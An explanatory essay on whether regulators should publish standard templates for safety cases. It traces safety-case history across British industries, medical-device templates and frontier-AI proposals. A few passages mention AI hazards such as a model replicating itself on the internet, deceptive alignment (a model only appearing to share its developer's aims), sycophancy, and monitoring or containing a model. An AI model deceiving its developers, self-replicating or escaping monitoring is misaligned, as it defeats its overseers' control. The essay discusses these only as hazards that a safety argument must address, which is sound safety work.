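# Should regulators publish fill-in templates for AI safety arguments?

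## What a safety case is and how much of it can be standardised

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. The firm that builds or runs the system writes the case. A reviewer, usually a regulator, then looks for weak points before deciding whether the system may operate. Nuclear plants, offshore oil platforms, military aircraft and some medical devices have safety cases. The wider term "assurance case" also covers arguments about properties such as security or reliability.

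In the last few years the idea of a safety case has spread to frontier AI, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable level of their time. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that Anthropic and Google DeepMind both refer to safety cases in their safety policies, and that the UK government's AI Security Institute made them a research agenda in 2024. These safety cases have no settled form. A regulator could publish a template that lays out the reasoning in advance and leaves blanks for the developer to fill. Other industries faced the question of whether regulators should do this long before AI, and most of the relevant experience comes from them.

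Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide an AI safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The objective defines what counts as safe enough. In their example, risk is unacceptable if a model has at least a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. The scope specifies when the argument holds, for instance only while certain safeguards are in place. For current models, they sketch an inability argument, which claims that a model is safe enough because it lacks the capability to cause the harm.

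Buhl and colleagues also distinguish a safety case from a safety framework, which is a developer's published policy on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. The framework covers all of the developer's frontier models, while a safety case covers only one. A developer can cite its framework in a safety case, but Buhl and colleagues want it to do more than show that it followed the framework. If the framework treats models below some capability threshold as safe, the developer also has to justify that threshold in the safety case.

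### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is the statement to be shown, the evidence is the facts or results that support it, and the argument is the reasoning that connects the two. A hazard is a potential source of harm. Claims that the firm has found the hazards and controlled them make up a large part of many safety cases.

Infusion pumps, which deliver fluids or drugs into a patient's body, provide a small example. Some pumps on the US market caused deaths through buffer overflows, in which a program writes more data into a block of memory than the block can hold. Wassyng, Singh and colleagues, in *Can Product Specific Assurance Case Templates be Used as Medical Device Standards?*, point out that commercial tools for static analysis (automatic checking of program code) find such faults easily. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) came to recommend that manufacturers run static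 analysis on all of a pump's software. Wassyng and colleagues set out the reasoning behind that advice as a claim, an argument and evidence. The claim is that the software is free of common runtime errors (errors that occur while the program runs). The argument is that static analysis left no unresolved anomalies, and the evidence is the analysis report.

The middle step is weaker than it looks, because a clean report supports the claim only if the tool can detect the errors in question, the engineers ran it on the same code that went into the pump, and they were right about every warning they dismissed. Wassyng and colleagues think many current assurance cases leave out this kind of reasoning, breaking a claim into smaller claims without explaining why the smaller ones, if true, add up to the larger. This is only expert testimony, since the cases they have seen are confidential and they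 cannot cite examples.

*The Practicalities of Goal-Based Safety Regulation* (Penny, Eaton and colleagues, 2001) describes the draft of SW01, the British rules for air traffic software, which dealt with the problem by asking for two kinds of evidence. Direct evidence bears on the claim itself, and backing evidence shows that the direct evidence can be trusted. For the pump, the analysis report is direct evidence, and a record of how reliably the tool catches known errors would be backing evidence.

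An acceptance criterion is a stated test that a piece of evidence must pass before it counts as support for a claim. A regulator might require, for example, that the analysis report cover every line of the released code. How much risk is acceptable is a separate question, which British law answers with a general principle from a 1949 court case. The operator must reduce risk until any further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. A regulator can apply this principle, usually called "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), for decades without specifying what makes a piece of evidence good.

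Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram, and two notations are common. In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a rectangle holds a claim, a circle refers to an item of evidence, and arrows run from each claim down to whatever supports it. A parallelogram can sit between a claim and its sub-claims to describe the reasoning, and other shapes record context and assumptions. The pump example would have one rectangle for the claim about runtime errors, a second below it for the claim that static analysis left no unresolved anomalies, and a circle for the report. Claims Arguments Evidence (CAE), developed by the firm Adelard, is simpler. Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)* lists only those three elements and makes the argument optional where the intended readers already understand the step. An argument drawn in either notation can still be unsound, and the Safety-Critical Systems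 Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) states that drawing an argument in GSN does not establish its truth.

### Where safety cases came from

The nuclear industry was the first to adopt safety cases. After the fire at the Windscale reactor in 1957, Parliament passed the Nuclear Installations Act 1959 and revised it in 1965, creating a licensing scheme that included a safety case. The chemical industry followed after an explosion at Flixborough killed 28 people on the site in 1974 and a major accident at Seveso in Italy two years later led to a European directive. From 1984, British manufacturers who handled dangerous substances had to write safety reports, which *Safety Cases* (Wilkinson, 2002) treats as safety cases under another name. The offshore oil industry adopted safety cases only after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 men, and Lord Cullen's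 public inquiry endorsed the approach.

Accidents only partly explain why British industries adopted safety cases. In rail, the King's Cross fire of 1987 and the Clapham crash of 1988 changed how the industry assessed risk. But the Railways (Safety Case) Regulations 1994 were also a response to privatisation, which was splitting one railway into many companies whose safety arrangements had to fit together. The Ministry of Defence wrote safety cases into its procurement standard in 1996. This history comes largely from *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016), a review of six British industries.

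Safety cases have kept spreading to new fields. The body that oversees health software in England's National Health Service requires them from manufacturers and operators, the FDA asks for them for infusion pumps, and Feakins and colleagues also list high-rise buildings. On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless vehicles, and Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes a safety-case approach as central to those rules. In civil aviation, air traffic services use safety cases, but regulators certify aircraft without them.

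### Goals and prescriptions

Safety cases belong to goal-setting regulation, in which the rules state the result to be achieved and leave the method to the regulated firm. Prescriptive rules, by contrast, state what the firm must do or write. Penny and colleagues illustrate the difference with a cliff. A goal-setting rule requires that people do not fall off it, while a prescriptive rule requires a rail one metre high along the edge. Wilkinson gives real examples of both. The Factories Act 1961 required employers to fence every dangerous part of machinery securely, without specifying which parts were dangerous or what the fence should look like. The Power Press Regulations 1965 barred anyone from using a press after its tools had been set until an appointed person had inspected and tested every safety device on it.

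Britain began moving from prescriptive rules towards goals in the 1970s, after a committee under Lord Robens reviewed workplace safety law. Penny and colleagues give several reasons for preferring goals. A firm that follows a prescriptive rule has met its legal duty, so if an accident still happens, the blame falls on whoever wrote the rule. Detailed rules are also based on past experience, so they suit new technology badly and can eventually stop firms from adopting better methods. Rules that name one technical solution can also shut out foreign suppliers who use another. The authors were not neutral, since two worked for the aviation regulator that was drafting SW01 and two for Adelard, which sells software for building safety arguments.

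Wilkinson reports that many people credited the prescriptive power press rules, together with active inspectors, with a dramatic fall in accidents, though he doubts whether anyone did the research to find out which factor mattered. The UK government's *Goals-based and rules-based approaches to regulation* finds that purely goals-based or purely rules-based systems are rare. In the offshore regime, for example, the operator chooses its own controls, but once the regulator has accepted the safety case, departing from those controls is an offence. SW01 also mixes the two styles. The regulator wrote the top of the argument, with four claims that every provider had to support, and set limits on acceptable evidence, but the provider wrote the rest.

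A published template for AI safety cases would also mix goal-setting with prescription. The rule might still set a goal (show that the model is acceptably safe), but the template would partly prescribe how to meet it. People who see the template as help with meeting a goal tend to like it, while those who see it as, in effect, a prescriptive rule expect the problems that Penny and colleagues describe.

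Safety cases are harder to assess when firms can choose how to argue, and the review by Sujan and colleagues shows this most clearly. In early 2011, experts surveyed the literature on the automotive, civil aviation, defence, nuclear, petrochemical and rail industries. Two colleagues checked each survey, and a workshop of practitioners discussed the results. The exercise was quick, and Sujan and colleagues accept that their method could miss things or let in bias. They found that many of these industries define acceptance criteria poorly. When every firm also argues in its own way, an understaffed regulator struggles to get better at judging the arguments. Researchers had put more effort into writing safety cases than into reviewing them. Some firms also did not know what a goal-setting regulator wanted, and the regulator had to supply detailed guidance after all.

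Industries adopted safety cases because spelling out the reasoning seemed obviously better than leaving it unsaid, but Sujan and colleagues found no empirical evidence that regulation based on safety cases works better than regulation without them. An official evaluation of the British chemical rules found no direct evidence of lower accident risk, and aircraft certification, which doesn't use safety cases, has an extremely low accident rate. A study of oil and gas in Australia and New Zealand did conclude that the industry still accepted safety cases as the most effective approach, but that finding is more about opinion than about accidents. Tim Kelly, who developed GSN, co-wrote the review, so its conclusion does not come from people hostile to the method. The lack of evidence also limits what anyone can say about templates, because ordinary safety cases have no measured benefit to compare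 them with.

The best-known failure is checkbox compliance, which means meeting the form of a requirement without doing the thinking it was meant to prompt. Defence writers call the result "paper safety". The inquiry into the loss of a British Nimrod military aircraft in 2006 criticised safety cases for this, and those cases were not written from a template. The complaint is therefore older than the proposal to standardise, though a template could make the problem worse.

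### From a blank page to a fixed form

Removing the specific details from the pump example turns it into a template. The version below adds an acceptance criterion of the kind a regulator might write.

| Part | Completed | Blank |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The pump's software is free of common runtime errors. | The software of [device, release number] is free of common runtime errors. |
| Argument | Static analysis left no unresolved anomalies. | Static analysis with [tool, version] left no unresolved anomalies. |
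| Evidence | The analysis report | [Report reference, date] |
| Acceptance criterion | The report covers all released code and gives a reason for each dismissed warning. | The same words, with nothing to fill in |

The publisher of a template has already written the reasoning, so the manufacturer only has to supply the facts. This saves work, and a reviewer who has read fifty completed templates knows where to look. But the template may not fit a manufacturer with a different argument. For example, the blank version above has no place for a firm to argue that it wrote its software in a strongly typed language, which rules out many of these errors from the start, and used a certified compiler to turn it into machine code. Wassyng and colleagues welcome this approach as an extra layer of assurance on top of static analysis.

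"Template" means different things to different writers. Wassyng and colleagues mean a nearly complete safety case for a class of products, which includes the argument, examples of evidence and acceptance criteria, and leaves some parts open to change during development. This is the sense that matters for AI regulation. A pattern is a smaller, reusable fragment of argument that can be combined with others. SCSC asks the pattern's author to say when it applies and what mistakes people commonly make with it. SCSC uses "template argument" more narrowly, for a way to avoid repetition within one safety case. An engineer draws the reasoning about software and hazards once, then attaches a table of names to fill in, such as fuel control software with the hazard of fuel starvation, and the same software with fuel exhaustion. The Ministry of Defence applied the word to its *Typical Content of a Safety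 Case Report* (2007), which describes what a report should contain, beginning with the executive summary, and which projects may tailor. This is closer to a contents list, because it sets the headings but leaves the writer free to decide the argument under each.

The table shows six degrees of standardisation and what each would mean for the maker of the pump.

| Degree | What the publisher fixes | What the pump maker writes |
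|---|---|---|
| Free form | Only the duty to show that the pump is acceptably safe | Everything, including whether runtime errors deserve a claim at all |
| Contents list | Headings, such as "Software" | The claims, reasoning and evidence under each heading |
| List of hazards to address | The dangers that every case must cover, such as a wrong dose after a software fault | How the design controls each one, and why that is enough |
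| Optional patterns | Fragments of argument, such as the static-analysis one | Its choice of fragments, the links between them, and its own reasoning where none fits |
| Full template with acceptance criteria | Nearly all of the argument, and the tests for evidence | Product details, evidence, and any changes the template allows |
| Fixed form with set answers | The questions and the permitted answers, such as "Static analysis complete: yes or no" | A choice among the answers |

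Real schemes do not always fit one row. SW01, for example, fixed more of the argument than a contents list does but much less than a full template. People can also support one degree of standardisation while doubting another. Penny and colleagues favoured goals over prescription, but still recommended worked examples and templates as training material because some defence contractors had found it hard to produce a reasonable argument by themselves. A regulator can standardise its own work too. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) leaves the licensed firm to write and own the safety case, but publishes guidance for its inspectors. According to ONR's *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026), the regulator has replaced two such guides with one, partly to remove unnecessary detail. The new guide, *Safety cases*, has an appendix on the qualities of a safety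 case and another on the traps that the Nimrod accident exposed.

Three more choices are separate from the degree of standardisation, although people often argue about them together. One is who publishes the common form, which could be the regulator, a standards body, an industry group or researchers. Wassyng and colleagues want manufacturers, academics and regulators to write it jointly, partly because regulators hold the accident data and partly because firms are more likely to accept a document they helped write. A form on a regulator's own website may have extra influence whatever its legal status, since a firm that wants approval has a reason to use it.

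Regulators also have to choose how binding a template is. A developer can ignore an optional template without giving a reason, can depart from a "comply or explain" template if it says why, and must follow a mandatory one. A detailed optional template can leave a developer more freedom than a short mandatory list, so how prescriptive a scheme is depends on how binding it is as well as how much it standardises.

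The last choice is whether the public can read the completed document. Sujan and colleagues note that safety cases are usually confidential, and Wassyng and colleagues regret this because it prevents manufacturers from seeing good and bad examples. A published template would give manufacturers one example without exposing any firm's product. Outsiders would still need the completed case and its evidence to check whether a firm had filled in the template honestly.

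## The case for a template published by the regulator

The argument for a template begins with a complaint about existing medical device standards. Most of those that cover software are process standards, which tell a manufacturer how to run its development project (plan, review, test, keep records) but set few tests for the finished device. In their 2015 paper, Wassyng and colleagues argue that a good process makes good devices more likely across a class but proves nothing about any one device. Their main example was infusion pumps. Pumps from many manufacturers were failing and harming patients, even though international standards already governed their development.

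They also complain that process standards can run to hundreds of pages and seldom give the reason for a clause. A firm that doesn't know what a clause is for may write many unneeded documents to be safe. A small firm may lack the staff to comply at all, for instance when a standard requires an independent team. And a firm can tick off every step without anyone checking whether it did the work well. Wassyng and colleagues offer the template as a remedy for this last problem, though people often raise the same objection to templates.

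### One argument for every pump

The FDA's request for assurance cases partly supplied the missing reasons, because each manufacturer now had to argue for its own device. But manufacturers could still all structure their arguments differently, which makes it hard for both firms and reviewers to get better at spotting flaws. Wassyng and colleagues think this is especially hard on a regulator like the FDA, which evaluates thousands of submissions a year.

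Their solution is to have a template ready for each type of device, such as infusion pumps or radiation treatment machines, before anyone starts developing one. The joint group writing the template could include people skilled at constructing arguments, whom most engineering teams lack. When someone found a flaw, the group would correct it for every later device. Most firms would change little beyond filling in the blanks, so reviewers would gain practice by assessing the same argument repeatedly.

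Small firms would learn from the acceptance criteria what the regulator expects, though Wassyng and colleagues concede that the technical demands may be stricter than today's and require better-trained people. They also expect a template to need updating less often than a process standard, because engineers' methods change more often than their views on what a safe pump must do. They had no template in use on which to test this prediction.

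If other people write the criteria before the evidence exists, it is also harder for a firm that has already built much of its system to find reasons to think the evidence it happens to have is good enough. Wassyng, Joannou and colleagues develop this point in a later book chapter, *New Standards for Trustworthy Cyber-Physical Systems*. The industrial assurance cases they had seen were clearly written by firms in that position. None set acceptance criteria, and the top claim of one amounted to "we followed an accepted process".

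### The top of the template

Wassyng and colleagues do not want the argument to be structured mainly around a list of controlled hazards, partly because nobody can prove that such a list is complete. They also think that a device that does its job badly becomes dangerous in ways the list may miss, because users find workarounds. They had heard of staff removing a protective cone from a radiation machine because they could not otherwise treat obese patients.

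The top claim in their template is therefore about the device doing its job. It states that the device adequately does what its designers intended, with tolerable risk of adverse effects, in its intended operating environment. Wassyng and colleagues divide it into four sub-claims:

- The requirements are correct, and they include the necessary safety and security constraints and the needs of the operator.
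- The implementation adequately meets those requirements and adds no uncontrolled hazards.
- The device is robust to changes that its makers can reasonably anticipate, and maintenance over its lifetime will not make it less safe.
- The device stays safe when its hardware malfunctions.

The hazard analysis still appears, but further down, under the sub-claims about requirements and implementation. This keeps product-specific details near the bottom, where a firm can revise them without changing the rest.

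Even if all four sub-claims are true, someone still has to show that together they make the top claim true. Ordinary GSN diagrams have no element for this, so Wassyng and colleagues added a box labelled R, for reasoning. In the published diagram, the box contains only a statement of what the argument must show. Wassyng and colleagues attribute the lack of detail to length limits, but they criticise other people's assurance cases for omitting this same step, and a shared template would have to supply it to justify its authority.

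The chapter has the same diagram, but replaces the fourth sub-claim, on safe behaviour during hardware malfunction, with a claim that people will operate the system within its defined operational assumptions. According to the chapter, these four sub-claims should not have to change from product to product. So the designers rewrote part of the level they expected to be most stable, and any argument that the original four were enough would need rewriting too. A supporter could fairly reply that a shared template ought to work this way, since a committee can make the correction once for everybody, but this assumes that the committee notices the problem before many firms have relied on the old version.

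### Options, deviations and mindless compliance

The chapter's template is also more flexible than a form with blanks, because manufacturers would follow only the branches that fit their product. Wassyng and colleagues give three examples from insulin pumps. Some pumps have a light for reading the screen in the dark, which affects battery use, so the template would have a branch for the light that other manufacturers can leave out. Some pumps use a standard connector for the tubing and others do not, so the manufacturer would follow exactly one of several branches. Some pumps accept blood glucose readings directly from a meter, some accept readings the user types in, and some allow both, so the manufacturer would follow one branch or both.

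A firm whose design fits none of the branches could change the template, provided it marked and documented the deviation. Because the reasoning is written out, a reviewer could trace which claims depended on any piece of evidence the firm replaced.

None of this stops a firm from filling in the template without thinking. Wassyng and colleagues admit in the 2015 paper that a template "always opens the door" to "mindless compliance". They answer that the assumptions, evidence requirements and acceptance criteria should counteract it, and that the firm still has to obtain the details of its own product. This is only partly convincing, because a firm can copy out an assumption without checking it, and an acceptance criterion does little unless somebody compares the evidence with it.

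The chapter lists the "check box mentality" among the problems still to solve and suggests a stronger remedy, in which template writers word each claim so that the developer has to consider how it applies to the device, and developers have to explain in writing why their evidence meets the criterion. This would probably help, but it would reduce the benefits of the original proposal. The more a firm has to explain in its own words, the less effort the template saves and the less alike the completed cases become.

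Wassyng and colleagues also say that much work remains to establish whether the approach is feasible and effective. In a talk the same year, *A Template for an Assurance Case*, Wassyng (2015) said that industry had to accept such a template and that some of the technical problems remained unsolved. *Assurance Case Templates* (Chowdhury, 2021), a doctoral thesis that Wassyng supervised, has since filled in part of the method with ten principles for building templates from existing standards. Chowdhury applied them to a car safety standard and a car cybersecurity guideline, then used the resulting template to look for weaknesses in over-the-air software updates for cars. Chowdhury also proposed twelve criteria for judging an assurance case and tried them out in a simple case study.

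Chowdhury's templates help firms comply with existing standards, so they do not test the stronger claim that a template could replace those standards. Annable, Lawford and colleagues (2026), a group that includes Wassyng, still name the need for a systematic way to produce sound and understandable assurance arguments as a major obstacle.

### Templates for AI systems

Researchers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, have made a similar proposal for AI in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). They reviewed 112 studies of safety cases and structured safety arguments. Many of the studies argued that a system was no worse than a baseline without establishing how safe the baseline was. Many did not state what made their evidence good enough, and no more than a tenth connected their claims to monitoring after release. Lee and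 colleagues think that writing a new kind of argument for each project will not work for AI, because the systems change too quickly and the people who must write the safety case have often never written one.

They offer something looser than the pump template. They classify the kinds of claim, argument and evidence that an AI safety case might contain, and combine them into four patterns. The patterns cover dangers that developers discover only through testing, tasks that have no agreed right answer, systems that keep changing, and decisions that depend on numerical thresholds. Each pattern gives the developer a skeleton, such as a claim that system X is at least as safe as comparator Z on stated measures. The developer must then name the comparator, set the tolerance, say what makes the evidence good enough, and state which changes would require a fresh assessment.

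Lee and colleagues also sketch three tools that would work with these templates. Developers would use a "builder" to turn risk assessments and test results into a safety case and update it with each new version. A government body or accredited third party would use a "validator" to check that the case was complete, consistent and in line with the relevant standards. Approved cases would go into a "registry", where oversight bodies could compare systems and trace changes.

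The registry shows most clearly what a regulator might gain from a common form. But Lee and colleagues accept that developers have no standard way of running many AI tests, which makes the results hard to reproduce or compare. Two registry entries could have identical headings but contain numbers that nobody can meaningfully compare. Standardising the argument would not fix that unless somebody also standardised the tests.

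### The tender evaluation example

Lee and colleagues' case study is about government tenders, where two people normally score each supplier's bid independently and then settle any disagreement. In a pilot system, OpenAI's GPT-4o replaced one of the two scorers, using the bid and the scoring criteria in its prompt. Bids have no definitive correct score, so Lee and colleagues used their pattern for tasks without a right answer. The claim was that a person working with the AI was at least as safe, fair and reliable as two people.

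They tested both arrangements on 200 synthetic tenders. Pairs of people were inconsistent 3.0% of the time and the mixed pairs 2.8%. The pattern measures marginal risk, which is the risk of the new arrangement minus the risk of the old one:

2.8% − 3.0% = −0.2 percentage points

The developer passes if this difference is no greater than a tolerance chosen in advance, here 5%. Lee and colleagues concluded that government could safely adopt the system to work alongside human reviewers or partly replace them.

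The claim is much stronger than the evidence for it. A difference of 0.2 percentage points across 200 tenders is less than half a tender. Two reviewers can also agree and both be wrong, or share the same bias, so consistency is weak evidence of fairness. Lee and colleagues say they also measured fairness, but the figures they give are for inconsistency.

The 5% tolerance is also unclear. The formula applies it to the difference between the two arrangements, but the summary of results compares it with the 2.8% rate itself. If it applies to the difference, the mixed pairs could have been inconsistent 8% of the time, more than twice as often as the human pairs, and still have passed.

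This partly supports the case for templates. The pattern has separate places for the claim, the tolerance and the evidence, so a reader can find the mismatch in a few minutes. But the pattern's own designers produced that mismatch when they filled it in, and a regulator should not expect less experienced developers to do better.

### From arguments to standards

Unlike Wassyng and colleagues, who want to replace standards with an argument, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) want regulators to turn arguments into standards. In *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems*, they recommend that regulators begin with soft guidelines on how they will assess safety cases, then convert these as far as possible into "hard standards", clear-cut requirements that a system either meets or fails. In aviation, for example, a navigation system must estimate an aircraft's position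 to within a circle of ten nautical miles' radius at a specified reliability. Clymer and colleagues prefer such rules because they are more objective and make it easier to hold people to account.

They say regulators have to understand the safety cases in detail before converting them into standards, and should keep the link between each standard and its supporting argument explicit. An explicit link would answer the complaint that clauses come without reasons.

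The AI example that Clymer and colleagues give is a commitment by Anthropic to secure a model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which anyone needs to run the model) if the model can survive and replicate on the internet. They argue roughly that a model is likely to be safe if it cannot replicate by itself, or if its weights are secure and the developer monitors its actions on the server well enough. A developer could meet the commitment about weights and still do no monitoring, in which case the argument would fail. Anyone who reads the argument beside the rule can see that a second rule is needed and that somebody must decide how much monitoring is enough, which someone who has only the rule would probably miss.

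Clymer and colleagues do not expect guidelines and standards to identify every danger. They also want independent experts to write a "risk case" arguing that the system is dangerous, which the regulator would weigh against the developer's safety case as if the system were on trial. Safety arguments often leave out important threats, and reviewers may not notice. A template helps reviewers notice when a threat its writers thought of is missing, and a regulator could also require a risk case, which could help with other threats.

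### From infusion pumps to general-purpose models

The argument for an infusion pump template depends on pumps being alike. Wassyng and colleagues say that a template has to be specific to one product domain, and that they have no proof yet that one structure can cover every product even within one domain. Their preliminary results were for infusion pumps, which all do much the same job, whereas a general-purpose AI model might both write software and answer medical questions.

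Their top claim refers to what the designers intended and to an intended operating environment, and a general-purpose model has neither in the same sense. It is hard to show that the model's requirements are correct or that the implementation meets them, because developers do not build it to a full specification. As Lee and colleagues point out, developers train the model and find out afterwards what it can do. It is also hard to show that the model is robust to change, since other people can fine-tune it (train it further) or connect it to new tools. A firm that builds a product on someone else's model may not even know when the model has changed.

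Wassyng and colleagues acknowledge a related limit. Their template cannot yet handle "open systems", which engineers make by combining existing systems. An AI agent that uses other companies' software and exchanges messages with other agents seems to fit this description closely. Reviewers might also gain less in practice from a template for frontier AI. The FDA's reviewers could learn from many similar pumps, whereas a regulator of frontier AI would see cases from only a few developers.

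The kind of argument may also change. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to begin with inability arguments, which claim that a model isn't able to do harm. As models become more capable, developers would have to argue that their safeguards contain the model, then that the model behaves well even where it could do harm, and eventually that trustworthy AI advisers have judged it safe. A pump template can be adapted to a new connector by adding a branch, but an inability template would be of no use for a model that has the dangerous ability. The regulator would need a different template that requires different evidence.

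Templates are more likely to work where the scope is narrow. Tender evaluation is a single task with an existing human process to compare against, and a regulator could plausibly write a template for it. Comparing each new version of a model with the last is riskier. If the tolerance is five percentage points each time, four updates could each pass and leave the system twenty points worse than the original. A template for successive versions would have to keep the same baseline throughout or cap the total decline.

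A regulator could also limit a template to one danger. Clymer and colleagues set out an inability argument whose form might suit this. Experts work out how someone could use the model to cause the harm, then design proxy tasks, which stand in for the harmful ones in tests. The developer fine-tunes the model to do the proxy tasks and shows that it still fails. The developer must also argue that fine-tuning would have brought out the ability if the model had it, that the model will not gain the ability after release, and that the experts were about as good as real attackers at finding ways to misuse the model.

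These steps could stay the same from one model to the next, with blanks for the tasks, the training method and the results. The acceptance criteria are harder to set. Clymer and colleagues wrote in 2024 that researchers did not yet understand well when fine-tuning reliably brings out an ability, so a regulator would have struggled to say how much fine-tuning was enough. The regulator might therefore have to leave the acceptance criteria blank, although in the pump example that was the only line the manufacturer did not have to fill in.

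## The case for leaving the argument to the developer

The main objection to a template is that developers would learn most from writing the argument themselves. The people who build a system usually know more than anyone else about how it could fail, but they may never organize that knowledge until they have to explain why the system is safe. If the regulator supplies the explanation, they can skip this step and go straight to collecting evidence.

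Some evidence for this comes from a 2003 literature review by the Vectra Group on how people saw the British safety case regime. The safety consultant Peter Wilkinson (2011) quotes it in his review of *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), a critical paper by the engineer Nancy Leveson. Vectra found good support for the view that the rules had improved the way firms identify and control hazards, largely because firms had to review their systems methodically. Some had never thought about their operations in such a structured way before. These findings are perceptions rather than accident figures, and they don't show that the benefit depended on firms devising the structure themselves. A firm that had never thought methodically about its hazards might have gained as much from a good template.

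### Working out the argument

*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) shows what the work involves, again using an infusion pump. The writer of the safety case first claims that the pump is adequately safe for routine use, then defines the terms. "Routine use", for example, means following the user's guide to treat the conditions in the treatment guidelines. Next, the writer divides the claim by hazard: low blood sugar, high blood sugar, and infection.

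At this point Hawkins wants the writer to pause before going down another level, look for ways this step could be wrong or become wrong later, and deal with them. The aim is to find out whether the claim is true, and the firm may change the pump as well as the document as a result. Independent reviewers then examine the case, perhaps several times, and the firm keeps it up to date once patients are using the pump.

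With a template, the firm would receive all the levels at once. It could still check each one for mistakes, but it would have less reason to, because the regulator has already endorsed the argument and the firm would have to explain any change. Hawkins illustrates the method with a simplified example and does not test whether it leads to safer pumps, so this account of how writing the argument helps is plausible but unproven.

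### Who answers for the reasoning

*A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management* (Kelly, 2003) describes the move from prescriptive rules to safety cases as shifting responsibility back onto developers and operators. A template would partly reverse that shift. If a pump harmed someone because its safety argument skipped a step, the manufacturer could point out that the regulator had written the argument.

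A template might not be as new as it sounds. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* suggests that the committees behind ordinary standards already construct a generic safety case, since their members presumably argue about safety when deciding what evidence to require. They don't usually write the argument down. On this view, a template is a standard that includes its reasons, which is an improvement for anyone who has to follow it. But the committee members would still learn the most from the discussion, and the firm's engineers would get only the result.

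In his speech *Zen and Safety Cases*, Haddon-Cave (2017), the judge who led the Nimrod inquiry, calls for safety cases to be "home-grown" and an aid to thinking. Leaving firms to write them does not guarantee this. In June 2026 the Hazards Forum brought together about 30 senior practitioners from major hazard industries and their regulators. According to its *Risk, Regulation and Innovation*, ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") increasingly means as low as the regulator will permit, which shifts the initiative for reducing risk from the operator to the regulator. Opponents of templates fear this outcome, but it has happened in industries where operators write their own arguments.

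### Hazards the template's writers did not foresee

Suppose a regulator had turned the pump argument into a form with three printed hazards. If a firm's pump took instructions from a phone app, the form would have no line for the danger that someone else's phone might send them. A conscientious firm would add one, but a firm in a hurry might assume that the regulator had thought of everything important. The template that Wassyng and colleagues propose has less of this problem because the firm still does its own hazard analysis. But their committee would have to set acceptance criteria without knowing every hazard that firms might find.

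This problem is more serious when the systems differ more from one another. Wilkinson makes this point about Leveson's comparison of American nuclear submarines with offshore oil. One organisation runs a fleet with only a few classes of submarine, so detailed rules can work. Offshore facilities range from drilling rigs to floating production vessels, many companies run them, and even platforms that look similar are typically unique in design and equipment. Frontier AI partly resembles both cases. A few companies build the models, but nobody can list all the settings in which people will use them.

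It is also unclear which hazards an AI safety case should cover. Feakins and colleagues point out that Clymer and colleagues count only catastrophes, such as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage, whereas a sycophantic model (one that tells users what they want to hear) might cause psychological harm far below that threshold. If a regulator's template covered only catastrophes, developers would have no reason to discuss sycophancy. The regulator might have chosen that limit deliberately and dealt with lesser harms elsewhere, but it would still have settled a disputed question for every developer.

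Developers who all use the same template are more likely to miss the same dangers. If five developers each work out their own argument, one of them may notice a danger that the other four missed, and a regulator who reads all five can then ask the others about it.

### An argument that grows with the system

Feakins and colleagues object most directly to a fixed argument. Responding to Clymer and colleagues' proposal to turn safety cases into hard standards, they write that safety cases are "not templates which are thereafter hardened into rules". Hard standards are static, but a safety case should change with the system from the start of development until retirement.

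Feakins and colleagues think that most work on AI safety cases starts too late. The developer finishes a model, then argues that it is safe to release because tests found nothing wrong with it. They contrast this with aerospace, where engineers test how aircraft withstand bird strikes, but an aircraft is safe to fly because of decisions they made throughout its development, not merely because it didn't crash in tests.

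They illustrate the alternative with a model that might help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The developer first tries to remove the danger through the training data, but finds that it cannot do so completely at this scale. It then trains the model on human feedback to discourage harmful answers. Because this is imperfect, it also uses deliberative alignment, which trains the model to reason about safety rules before answering. Whoever is responsible for the risk must then decide whether to accept the remaining risk, including the possibility that training on human feedback has made the model more sycophantic. If the developer first opened a template just before release, it might report good test results and say very little about these choices.

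This objection concerns when developers write the argument as much as who writes it. Wassyng and colleagues want the template ready before development starts, so a developer could consult it while choosing the training data. A regulator could also require a new version at each stage.

Feakins and colleagues even provide an example that a regulator could publish as a template, with the details left blank. Its top claim is that the AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. They divide this claim into two hazardous events, weapons capabilities and deceptive alignment (a model that only appears to share its developer's aims). For each event, they set out controls for development, deployment and the period after release.

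They also support some common material. They would like industry standards for particular hazards and hope to build on existing work on argument patterns for language models. They see the lack of established standards as a serious problem because it leaves developers with little to derive detailed safety requirements from. Their position is compatible with an optional template that developers revise as they learn, but not with a fixed one that they complete once.

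Their appeal to experience is less convincing. They argue that the reason to use safety cases in AI is their success in other industries, and that this reason disappears if AI developers abandon those industries' methods. But Sujan and colleagues found no empirical evidence that safety-case regulation works better than the alternatives. Without such evidence, it is hard to know which traditional methods are essential.

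### Room for new methods

Buhl and colleagues defend flexibility on more practical grounds, although they compare safety cases with specific rules, such as a required test or training technique, rather than templates. Like Penny and colleagues, they warn that rules can become outdated. They add that rules give developers little incentive to invent safety methods that go beyond them, and require the regulator to identify adequate methods even though developers tend to have more information, money and expertise.

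These points do not all apply to templates, because a template need not prescribe any safety method, but the one about incentives mostly does. A developer might find a better way to show that its model is safe, perhaps by examining the model's internal workings as well as testing its behaviour. If the template has no place for this evidence, the developer has to persuade reviewers to accept an unfamiliar argument, while a competitor that fills in the usual blanks may get a decision sooner. Developers would then have less reason to use the better method, even though the template does not forbid it.

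Buhl and colleagues accept that flexibility has drawbacks. Rules give developers more legal certainty, and regulators can enforce them more consistently. Outsiders can also read a public rule more easily than a long, technical and perhaps confidential safety case. A template might reduce these problems, and Buhl and colleagues mention templates as a way to make documentation cheaper.

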